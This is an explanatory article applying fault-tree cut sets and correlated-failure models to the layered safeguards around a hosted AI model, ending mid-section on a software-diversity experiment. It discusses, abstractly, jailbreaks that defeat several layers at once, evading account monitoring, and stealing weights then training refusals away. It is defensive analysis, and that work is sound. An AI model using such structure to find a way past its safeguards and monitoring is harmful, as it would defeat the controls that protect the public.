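# Cut-set order and single points of failure in layered AI safeguards

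## Fault trees, cut sets and the safeguards around an AI model

Companies that develop powerful AI models place several safeguards around them, so that if some fail, the others still prevent harm. Engineers call this defense in depth, and the nuclear industry has relied on it since the 1950s. The protection it gives depends on how many separate failures a harm requires. Reliability engineers normally find this number by drawing a fault tree, identifying the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the harm, and counting the failures in each. The method needs little change for AI models, though they differ from reactors in ways that affect the count, above all because people attack them on purpose.

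### Two pumps and a power feed

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a particular harm or loss can happen. The analyst puts the harm at the top, as the top event, and works downward, asking what could directly cause it and then what could cause each of those events. The analyst stops at basic events, which are failures that the tree does not break down further. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. With an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if all the events below it occur. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

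In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise choosing the top event carefully. If it is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analysis misses most of the system. Their examples range from the loss of a spacecraft and its crew to a car that does not start when the driver turns the key. They also warn that a fault tree covers only the failures that lead to its top event, and among those only the ones the analyst finds credible, so it is not a list of everything that can go wrong.

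For example, a reactor might need cooling water and have two pumps, either of which can supply enough by itself. The top event is that no water reaches the reactor. If we ignore the pipes, the basic events are the breakdown of pump 1 and the breakdown of pump 2. An AND gate joins them because the water stops only if both pumps break down.

A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its events leaves a combination that no longer causes the top event. Here the only minimal cut set is the breakdown of both pumps. Its order, the number of basic events in it, is two. A system's order is that of its smallest minimal cut set, so this system also has order two.

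Now suppose that both pumps draw electricity from one power feed. Each pump can stop because it breaks down or because the feed fails, so the tree gains an OR gate under each pump, and the feed failure appears under both. "The feed fails and pump 1 breaks down" is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the feed failure stops both pumps whatever the condition of pump 1. Simplifying the tree with Boolean algebra leaves two minimal cut sets, the failure of the feed and the breakdown of both pumps. The first has order one, so the system also has order one. The feed failure is a single point of failure, a basic event that causes the top event by itself.

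| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Order of the system |
|---|---|---|
| One pump, feed ignored | Pump breaks down | 1 |
| Two pumps, feed ignored | Both pumps break down | 2 |
| Two pumps on one feed | Feed fails; or both pumps break down | 1 |
| Three pumps on one feed | Feed fails; or all three pumps break down | 1 |
| Two pumps, each on its own feed | Pump 1 or its feed fails, together with pump 2 or its feed | 2 |

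Engineers rank minimal cut sets by order because order is a rough guide to likelihood. Vesely and colleagues calculate that if each component has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a minimal cut set of order one has a probability of about one in 1,000, one of order two about one in a million, and one of order three about one in a billion. On those figures, losing the shared feed is a thousand times more likely than both pumps breaking down, and a third pump on the same feed adds cost but almost no safety. However, real components fail at different rates, and multiplying their probabilities is valid only if they fail independently.

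Analysts can easily get the order wrong. An analyst who drew the tree with the pumps alone would report order two for a plant whose true order is one, and the error would not be visible in the finished diagram, because an AND gate does not show why the events below it occur. Vesely and colleagues therefore tell analysts to search separately for common causes, which are single events or conditions that make several layers, or here several pumps, fail together. Their checklist includes energy sources that do not appear in the tree, a shared manufacturer, a shared location, and the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

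H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1962 for a US Air Force study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, and Boeing was applying them to civil aircraft by about 1966. NASA adopted them late. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which put the agency off numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The same handbook dates the nuclear industry's use of such analysis to the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Chemical and pharmaceutical manufacturers now use fault trees too.

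### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The idea of several lines of defense is older than the fault tree. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces it to the trenches of the First World War. By 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission was arguing that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". In a fault tree, this would mean that every cut set for danger to the public has order three or more, because it includes the loss of the core and the failure of both additional lines.

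Later definitions of defense in depth also require the layers to be independent. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Defense in depth* calls for independent and redundant layers, without exclusive reliance on any one of them, however robust. The 2006 safety principles of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) state that when operators apply defense in depth properly, no single technical, human or organizational failure can cause harm. This amounts to requiring that the system have no minimal cut set of order one. The IAEA treats the independent effectiveness of each level as a necessary part of defense in depth. Two pumps that share a feed do not meet this condition, because losing the feed stops both.

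Drouin also uses pumps to distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Redundancy means having more than one pump. Independence means that each pump has its own piping and compartment. Diversity means that the pumps work in different ways, such as one driven by an electric motor and one by steam. Two identical electric pumps on one feed provide only redundancy. Replacing one with a steam pump would remove the feed as a single point of failure and also protect the plant against a design fault common to both motors.

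The best-known picture of layered defense comes from *Human error*, an article on accidents in medicine in which the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes in these slices keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, which tend to be brief. Others come from latent conditions, such as a poor design or an unworkable procedure, which can lie dormant for years.

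In the Swiss cheese model, each extra slice makes an alignment of holes much rarer if the holes move at random and those in one slice are independent of those in the next. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, makes the first assumption explicit, stating that the holes open and close at random and that the model directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Reason's own material does not always fit these assumptions. A latent condition can keep a hole open for a long time. At Chernobyl, in Reason's account, the operators switched off successive safety systems, so the same people opened several holes.

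The metaphor is also loose enough that experts disagree about what it means. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them working in health care quality, who described themselves as quite or very familiar with the model. On average, their answers matched Perneger's reading on about two thirds of the questionnaire's statements. When asked how to make a system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and only 27 chose adding a slice. A list of minimal cut sets leaves less room for interpretation because each entry specifies which failures must occur together.

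Deliberate attack is a bigger problem for the Swiss cheese model than loose wording is. Attackers search for holes instead of waiting for them to line up, try again after each failure and keep whatever works. Holes in software also move less than those in Reason's model, because the weaknesses of an AI model or a filter are largely the same for every user until the developer changes it. Nuclear security has a related problem. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, observes that the successive barriers around a site are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and all need a response force to stop the intruder. Gregoire adds that designers have ample guidance on independent levels of defense against accidents but none on independent levels against intruders.

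### The layers around a hosted model

A large AI model consists of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers. Every request passes through equipment the developer controls, so the developer can add safeguards before, inside and after the model.

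One example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026 and offered to the general public, apart from a suspension soon afterwards. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage.

Access vetting happens before any request, when the developer decides who may use a model or use it with fewer restrictions. Fable 5 is open to ordinary customers, so vetting provides little protection there. But Anthropic supplies the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and without some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a program for selected life scientists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. In these programs, vetting replaces other layers instead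 of adding to them. A criminal who took over an account at a vetted security firm would have fewer layers to defeat than an anonymous subscriber would.

The next safeguard is the input classifier, a separate AI system that checks a request for signs of misuse before the main model answers. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. They also check for attempts to get around the safeguards. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so most requests about biology and chemistry go to the older model, including harmless ones. Even so, the switch happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to the company's early data.

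A request that clears the input classifier reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This layer, refusal training, is built into the model's weights rather than run as a separate program. The launch announcement does not describe how Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse. It does report that an automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behavior, which the company defines to include cooperation with a user's misuse. Anthropic expects the same of Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model.

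An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is produced, or just afterwards, and can stop it. This check is there because a harmless-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. In the announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers that respond to requests but does not mention a separate one for answers. For the wider set of safeguards, Anthropic refers readers to the model's system card, a longer safety document.

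Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. The developer's staff and software look for patterns across many requests, and the developer can ban an account or block a method they find. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic, including that of business customers, be kept for 30 days so that it could find new attack methods and attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring cannot take back an answer a user already has, so it is most useful where the harm takes a long series of requests, as a complicated cyberattack might, and much less useful where one answer is enough.

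The developer protects the weights, the files in which it stores the model, with ordinary computer security, such as encryption, strict limits on which employees and programs can open the files, and checks on data leaving the network. None of the layers described so far prevents someone from copying these files. Customer requests do not pass through these security measures, and a thief who defeats them can run the model without sending the developer any requests. A competitor can get much the same result more slowly through distillation, by collecting enough of the model's answers to imitate it. Anthropic says it has a distillation classifier because the imitation could reach the public without appropriate safeguards.

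### Jailbreaks and the number of failures

A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak works only for a few requests or one kind of task. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new method for each one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

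The word "universal" describes the range of requests a method works on, not how many layers it defeats. One method might overcome refusal training on every subject but still trip the input classifier each time. Another might get past both classifiers and the model's training but leave evidence that gets the attacker banned within a day. If an attacker needs one method to beat the classifiers and another to evade account monitoring, the minimal cut set has order two. If a single method does both, it is a single point of failure, like the power feed behind the two pumps, and the number of layers on the developer's diagram no longer indicates how safe the model is. Theft of the weights is also a single point of failure if a stolen copy is all an attacker needs.

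## Finding the minimal cut sets of a layered safeguard

The minimal cut sets of a system with two pumps and a power feed are easy to see in a sketch. They are harder to see for the safeguards around an AI model, because one attack can defeat several layers and so appear in several places in the fault tree. Engineers therefore translate the tree into Boolean algebra, which treats each event as either happening or not, and simplify the result by fixed rules.

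### Four layers and one jailbreak

Take a hosted model with four layers, any of which can prevent the harm by itself. The top event is that a user completes a serious harm with the model's help. Each layer has one basic event:

| Symbol | Basic event |
|---|---|
| R | Refusal training fails, so the model gives the help |
| I | The input classifier misses the request |
| O | The output classifier misses the answer |
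| M | Monitoring fails to stop the user in time |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards like these and recommends layering them because each current technique is flawed. The words "in time" matter in the definition of M because a ban that comes after the user has finished counts as a failure of monitoring. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to specify both what goes wrong and when.

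In this notation, events written side by side all happen, and "or" means at least one of them happens. The harm requires all four failures, so the whole tree is RIOM. Its only minimal cut set contains four events, so its order is four.

Now add J, a jailbreak that defeats refusal training and both classifiers. The user gets past refusal training if R or J happens, past the input classifier if I or J happens, and past the output classifier if O or J happens. R, I and O now stand for failures with any cause other than J. Monitoring still has to fail separately. The top event, T, becomes:

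T = (R or J)(I or J)(O or J)M

Three rules turn this into a list of minimal cut sets. Brackets multiply out as in ordinary algebra, so X(Y or Z) = XY or XZ. Listing an event twice adds nothing, so XX = X. By the absorption law, X or XY = X, because if X alone is enough to cause the top event, the combination of X and Y is redundant. This is why "the feed fails and pump 1 breaks down" was not a minimal cut set in the pump example.

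Multiplying the first two brackets gives:

(R or J)(I or J) = RI or RJ or IJ or JJ

JJ is the same as J, and J absorbs RJ and IJ, which leaves RI or J. Multiplying that by the third bracket gives:

(RI or J)(O or J) = RIO or RIJ or JO or JJ

Again JJ becomes J and absorbs the other terms that contain it, which leaves RIO or J. The last step brings in monitoring:

T = (RIO or J)M = RIOM or JM

Neither term contains the other, so the reduction ends here. RIOM has four events and JM has two, so the smallest cut set has order two. The developer runs four layers, but once an attacker has J, only monitoring has to fail.

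If J also defeats monitoring, M becomes (M or J) and the expression reduces to RIOM or J. J is then a single point of failure, so the order is one.

Vesely and colleagues negate the whole expression to find the minimal path sets. Each is a smallest group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. When J leaves monitoring intact, there are four: M alone, J with R, J with I, and J with O. The developer therefore prevents the harm if monitoring works, or if J does not happen and at least one of the other three layers holds. When J defeats monitoring too, J appears in every path set, so the developer cannot prevent the harm without preventing J.

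### The MOCUS algorithm

Real fault trees are usually too large to reduce by hand. In 1972, Fussell and Vesely proposed an algorithm for reducing them called MOCUS ("method for obtaining cut sets"). *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm* (Rauzy, 2003) describes it as the core of many fault tree programs.

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) presents MOCUS as a table that starts with a single cell containing the top event. At each step down the tree, the algorithm replaces a gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, because all of them must occur. An OR gate produces a separate row for each input, because any one is enough. When only basic events remain, each row is a cut set, and the algorithm deletes those that are not minimal.

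In the example, let G1 be the event that the user gets past refusal training, G2 that the user gets past the input classifier, and G3 that the user gets past the output classifier. Each is an OR gate with J as one of its inputs. The table then develops as follows:

| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| Start with the top event | T |
| Replace T, an AND gate | G1 G2 G3 M |
| Replace G1, an OR gate | R G2 G3 M; J G2 G3 M |
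| Replace G2, an OR gate | R I G3 M; R J G3 M; J I G3 M; J J G3 M |
| Replace G3, an OR gate | R I O M; R I J M; R J O M; R J J M; J I O M; J I J M; J J O M; J J J M |
| Delete repeats within rows | RIOM; RIJM; RJOM; RJM; JIOM; JIM; JOM; JM |
| Delete rows that contain another row | RIOM; JM |

The last step applies the absorption law again. This removes six of the eight rows, because each of the six contains both J and M, and JM is already a row by itself.

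These redundant rows appear because J is a repeated event. According to PTC's *MOCUS*, a page in a software manual, a repeated event affects several parts of a tree and happens in all of them at once. Olmes and Wolf (1979), in *A Modular Approach to Fault Tree Analysis*, work through a tree with two repeated events and also get eight rows, four of them minimal. If a tree has only AND and OR gates and no repeated events, every row is already minimal. If an analyst of AI safeguards finds nothing to delete, no event in the tree affects two layers. The developer should then ask whether the system really has no such event or the analyst missed one.

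Because MOCUS works from the top, it can produce many rows that it later deletes. With ten layers that all share J, it would generate 1,024 rows and keep two. Olmes and Wolf also describe MICSUP, a program that starts from the lowest gates and can delete redundant sets as soon as they appear. The hand reduction above saved work in a similar way by applying the absorption law after each multiplication.

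Even minimal cut sets can be too numerous to list. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Programs therefore often discard sets with more than a chosen number of events. WASH-1400, a large US study of reactor safety, kept only sets of one or two events when calculating the effect of independent failures, and examined larger sets only for common causes.

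A limit of two events per cut set would keep JM and discard RIOM, which might be a reasonable simplification. But if the analyst had left J out of the tree, the same limit would discard RIOM and leave an empty list. The system would then appear to have no important way to fail, because the analyst had missed the most important one, JM.

### Adding probabilities

Suppose, for illustration, that for one determined attacker the probability of R is 0.1, of I 0.05, of O 0.05, of M 0.2 and of J 0.01. We can get a good estimate of the top event's probability by treating the events as independent, multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set, and adding the products.

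| Case | Minimal cut sets | Order | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No J | RIOM | 4 | 0.00005 |
| J defeats refusal training and both classifiers | JM; RIOM | 2 | about 0.00205 |
| J defeats monitoring too | J; RIOM | 1 | about 0.01 |

In the second case, JM contributes 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and RIOM contributes 0.00005. Their sum, 0.00205, slightly overstates the total because it double-counts the cases in which both sets occur. Jahanian gives a more accurate formula that first factors out any event common to all the sets. Here that event is M, and the formula gives 0.0020495, so the simple sum is accurate enough.

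J is rarer than the failure of any one layer, yet it makes the harm 41 times more likely. If J also defeats monitoring, the harm becomes about 200 times more likely than without J. A developer therefore cannot estimate the safety of a set of layers from their separate miss rates alone.

The cut sets also show which improvements would help most. Vesely and colleagues measure a cut set's importance by its share of the total probability, and a basic event's importance by the combined share of the sets that contain it. In the second case, JM accounts for about 98 percent of the risk, so J has an importance of about 98 percent. M has an importance of 100 percent, and R, I and O have about 2 percent each.

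Suppose the developer improves the input classifier so that the probability of I falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If the probability of J stays the same, the total risk falls by only about 2 percent. Halving the probability of J would cut the risk by almost half, and halving that of M would cut it by exactly half. A better classifier might also stop some of the jailbreaks that J represents, and would then help much more. The developer would therefore want to test the classifier against attacks that also defeat the other layers, as well as ordinary harmful requests.

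A system's cut-set order does not determine whether its probability of failure is below a given limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that safeguards keep risk below a specified level, which is a test of probability. If the limit in the example were 0.001 per attacker, the system would pass without J and fail with it. Reducing J's probability to 0.001 would lower the total to 0.00025, and the system would pass again, although its order would still be two.

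All of these figures assume independence, which Vesely and colleagues call an optimal condition. They warn that when every minimal cut set has at least two events, the true probability may be much higher than the calculated one, which is then more useful for comparing designs than as an absolute number. Adding J to the tree accounts for only one shared cause. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats correlated failures as a central issue for defense in depth in AI.

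### Stolen weights and events that are certain

A thief who copies the model weights leaves the classifiers and the monitoring behind on the developer's servers. Refusal training goes with the copy, but the thief can try to remove it by further training. This gives two new basic events. W is the theft of the weights, and F is the thief training the refusals away. With this branch, the example becomes:

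T = JM or RIOM or WF

The new term shares no events with the others, so nothing cancels. WF has two events, so the theft branch as written leaves the order at two.

However, F differs from the other basic events because it can happen only after W. Vesely and colleagues advise writing such an event as "F, given that W has happened", so that its probability is conditional on W. If anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, that probability is one. Boolean algebra represents a certain event as 1, and W combined with 1 is just W. The cut set WF therefore becomes W, and its order falls to one. The thief still has to retrain the model, but that step no longer counts as a barrier.

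The thief might instead try to jailbreak the copy, or its refusal training might fail anyway. These possibilities would add the terms WJ and WR, but once F is certain, W absorbs both.

Few events are completely certain, so the analyst must decide when one is close enough to certain to leave out of a cut set. Jahanian gives the example of a gas pipe with a shutoff valve and, upstream of it, a relief valve. In one path to an explosion, the pipe leaks, the shutoff valve closes as it should, and the relief valve then fails to release the pressure that builds up. The shutoff valve nearly always works, so some analysts drop its success from the cut set, reducing the set from three events to two. If the valve has a 95 percent chance of working and each of the other events has a 5 percent chance, this raises the calculated probability of an explosion from 0.0025 to about 0.0026.

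The same simplification has a larger effect on the order in the theft branch. If F has a probability of 0.95, treating it as certain overstates the contribution of theft by only about 5 percent, but it changes the order from two to one. An analyst who kept F in the count could report order two for a system in which theft almost always leads to an unrestricted model. If retraining worked only one time in ten, the need to retrain would be a real barrier, and F should stay in the count. The algebra doesn't determine how probable an event must be to be treated as certain, so a report of a system's order should state which events the analyst treated that way.

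The probabilities for R, I, O, M and J are per attacker, but the probability for W has to cover a period of time, such as a year, because a single theft can help everyone who obtains a copy. To compare the two branches, the developer would need to estimate how many attackers would try to misuse the hosted model in that period.

### How definitions change the order

The order of the example also depends on how the analyst defines the harm and the basic events. The table below leaves out theft and starts from the case where J defeats refusal training and both classifiers. Each row after the first makes one change.

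| Definition | Minimal cut sets | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | JM; RIOM | 2 |
| The top event is one harmful answer | J; RIO | 1 |
| Society's defenses must also fail (D) | JMD; RIOMD | 3 |
| The attacker's attempt counts as an event (A) | AJM; ARIOM | 3 |
| J becomes two events: a method exists (E) and the attacker obtains it (K) | EKM; RIOM | 3 |
| M becomes two events: automated checks miss the user (M1) and human reviewers do too (M2) | JM1M2; RIOM1M2 | 3 |

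The choice of top event makes the most obvious difference to the cut sets. If the top event is a single harmful answer, which monitoring usually cannot prevent, M drops out and J is a single point of failure. This top event is the safer choice when one answer is enough to cause the harm. For a long cyberattack, using the completed harm as the top event accounts for monitoring's ability to stop the attack partway through.

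Defenses outside the company can raise the count further. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aims to make dangerous capabilities difficult or unappealing to access, and includes "societal readiness" measures, which use AI to strengthen society's defenses so that severe harm still takes considerable skill and resources. An analyst could reasonably count the failure of those defenses as another basic event, D, which would raise the order without any change to the model or its safeguards. But a developer that did so would be taking credit for a barrier it may not control, so it would be clearer to report the order for the developer's own layers separately.

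Counting the attacker's attempt has a similar effect. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, analyzes accidents that begin with an initiating event, such as a leak, and continue only if a safety barrier fails. In Vatn's example, the initiating event needs two basic events and so does the failure of the barrier. One basic event can contribute to both, so the smallest minimal cut set for the accident has three events instead of four. Considered without the initiating event, the barrier has order two. (Vatn's final list has seven sets, but two of them contain this three-event set, and the absorption law reduces the list to five.)

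Vatn's approach makes sense for accidents, since leaks are rare and engineers can work to make them rarer. In the AI example, it would add A to every minimal cut set. Even a jailbreak that defeated every layer would then be part of a cut set of order two, and no safeguard could be a single point of failure because someone would always have to attack first. For a model with very many users, attempted misuse is close to certain, so A should drop out for the same reason that F did. For safeguards, it is better to assume that the attempt happens and count only what must go wrong afterwards. How often people attack still matters when the developer estimates total risk.

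The level of detail in a fault tree affects the lowest cut-set order in some cases but not in others. Vesely and colleagues analyze a tank that will burst if its pump runs for more than 60 seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump, with a timer as a backup. Their detailed tree has five minimal cut sets of order one and 24 of order two. Combining some of the causes of each component's failure reduces these numbers to three and ten, and a further simplified tree has two and three. The lowest order is one in every version because the events they combined or left out were alternatives, any one of which would be enough.

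Olmes and Wolf use the same property to shorten long lists. Their fault tree for a reactor protection circuit has 100 minimal cut sets. Six of its basic events are interchangeable, and treating them as a single module reduces 84 of the sets to 14. This grouping does not change how many failures any set requires.

Dividing an event into parts that must all happen changes the order. If monitoring consists of automated checks and human reviewers, and either could stop the user, then replacing M with M1 (the checks fail) and M2 (the reviewers fail) raises the order from two to three. This is justified if the two work separately. If the reviewers see only the accounts that the automated checks flag, they cannot catch a user whom the checks miss. M1 is then enough to defeat monitoring, and the order returns to two.

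Dividing J is less convincing. An analyst could say that a working method must exist (E) and the attacker must obtain it (K), which again gives order three. But if a method that defeats these three layers almost certainly exists, E can be removed and the minimal cut set returns to two events, K and M. Vesely and colleagues recommend that analysts calculating probabilities stop at the level of detail for which they can get failure data. For AI safeguards, that would often mean one basic event for each layer, whose miss rate on harmful requests developers can measure, and one for each known way to defeat several layers together.

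Order therefore depends on the analyst's model of the system as well as on the system itself. Jahanian makes a related point about AND gates, writing that if two events together lead to a third in a fault tree, "that is only because the analyst defines it so". Two careful analysts could report different orders for the same safeguards because they chose different top events or treated different events as certain. Comparing the orders that two AI developers report would be meaningful only if both used the same definitions.

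Once the analyst has fixed the top event and the basic events, and has determined which combinations cause the harm, the minimal cut sets are unique, so their order does not depend on how the analyst draws the tree. Whether a jailbreak such as J exists depends on the safeguards, and leaving it out of the tree does not make them safer. When Vesely and colleagues give students the pressure tank as an exercise, the most common mistake is to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch. Those students miss a relay that can keep the pump running by itself and accounts for 86 percent of the calculated risk. An analyst who goes straight from the harm to the four layers, without asking what could defeat several of them together, will miss J in the same way and report order four for a system whose order is two.

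## How shared causes change the chance that all layers fail

The probabilities in the four-layer example were calculated as if the layers fail independently, so that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The chance that two layers both miss a request is the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate on the requests that the first one missed. That second rate equals the second layer's overall miss rate if failures are independent, but otherwise it can be far higher or lower.

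Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach two classifiers, and each classifier misses 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the second classifier misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first, so the joint miss rate is 0.01. If both miss the same 100 requests, the joint miss rate is 0.1 and the second classifier adds nothing. If the second catches everything the first misses, the joint miss rate is zero. Each classifier has a miss rate of 0.1 in all three cases, so a developer who tests the classifiers separately cannot tell which case applies.

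The gap between independent and correlated failure grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the arithmetic for ten safety techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten fail or none do, it is one in ten. In that case, a single technique with a 1 percent chance of failing would be ten times safer than all ten together.

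Developers cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in ten billion by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes ten times as many. By the same rule, one in ten billion would take about 46 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers therefore need a model of how failures depend on one another.

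### Correlation between two layers

The simplest model uses a correlation coefficient, ρ, which measures how strongly two layers' misses go together. It is zero if they are independent and one if the layers miss exactly the same requests. For layers with miss rates p1 and p2:

joint miss rate = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two classifiers miss independently, and the second corrects for the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 0.1 and ρ is 0.4, the square root is 0.09 and the correction is 0.036. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.046 instead of 0.01, and 46 of the 1,000 requests get past both classifiers.

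The second classifier is still worth having, because 100 requests would get through without it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured correlations among seven AI safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They note that positive correlation reduces the gain from another layer but does not eliminate it, provided the new layer blocks something the existing one admits.

Correlation matters more as the layers get better. If both miss rates fall to 0.01 and ρ stays at 0.4, the joint miss rate is about 0.0041, which is 41 times what it would be if the layers were independent. This tenfold improvement in each layer cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of only about 11, compared with 100 for independent layers.

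The coefficient can also mislead when the layers have different miss rates because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it can reach one only if the rates are equal. If a strict layer misses 1 percent of requests and a lax one misses 10 percent, including everything the strict one misses, the lax layer adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.3. A developer who took that to mean the layers were nearly independent would expect a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent.

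The formula also does not extend to three layers. If each of three layers has a miss rate of 0.1 and each pair has a ρ of 0.4, the share of requests that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to 0.046, depending on whether the different pairs miss the same requests. To find the share, the developer has to count the requests that every layer misses or assume something about why layers fail together.

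### The beta factor

The beta factor model makes such an assumption. It divides each component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that disables the whole group at once. The fraction in the second category is β. For two layers that each have a miss rate of p:

joint miss rate = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

When p is 0.1 and β is 0.2, each layer misses 8% of requests from independent causes and 2% from the shared cause. Independent causes make both layers miss the same request 8% × 8%, or 0.64%, of the time. Adding the shared 2% gives a joint miss rate of about 2.6%.

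Adding layers reduces only the first term. A third layer brings the joint miss rate down to 0.0205, but further layers cannot bring it below 0.02. The developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. According to an NRC handbook, nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced it with the Multiple Greek Letter model, which also covers causes that disable only some components. The two models give the same result for two components. For three layers, suppose that half of each layer's shared failures affect all three layers and half affect only one other layer. The joint miss rate is then about 0.012 instead of 0.0205. The Multiple Greek Letter model suits AI safeguards because a jailbreak can defeat some layers and not others.

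Nuclear engineers estimate these fractions from operating records. The NRC's database contains 341 common-cause failures for 1989 to 2021. An AI developer could estimate β from its own tests, but the estimate would apply only to the attacks in those tests, and one new jailbreak could make it obsolete.

The handbook also describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup feedwater pumps. Driving the pumps in different ways does not protect against a fault in a part that both kinds contain.

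### Shared difficulty

Layers can also fail together without any one cause disabling them, because some requests are harder for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this for software in 1985. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the model defines the difficulty of an input as the probability that a program would fail on it, if we picked the program at random from all those that programmers might have written. For any particular input, two programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

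joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative. Assuming independence therefore never overstates the joint failure rate in this model, and understates it whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose two safeguards both miss each request in one half of harmful requests with probability 0.02, and each request in the other half with probability 0.18. The average miss probability is 0.1. Each request's probability differs from that average by 0.08, so the variance is 0.0064 and the joint miss rate is 0.1² + 0.0064 = 0.0164.

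The extra 0.0064 exists because a miss is evidence that the request was hard. A request starts with a 50 percent chance of being from the harder half. Once the first layer has missed it, that chance is 90 percent, because the first layer misses hard requests nine times as often as easy ones. The probability that the second layer also misses it therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.164.

The effect can be much larger when failures cluster on a few unusual inputs. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, all the programs' failures fall in the same 1 percent of inputs, and a program picked at random fails with a probability of 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with a probability of about 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

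The table compares the models for layers that each have a miss rate of 0.1.

| Number of layers | Independent | Shared difficulty (0.02 and 0.18) | Beta factor (β = 0.2) | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0164 | 0.0264 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0029 | 0.0205 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 56 million | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Each extra layer still helps under shared difficulty, though less than it would if the layers failed independently. But extra layers soon stop helping if a shared cause can defeat every layer.

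### An experiment with 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that two teams can work without contact and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. This mattered in practice for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently.

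In 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

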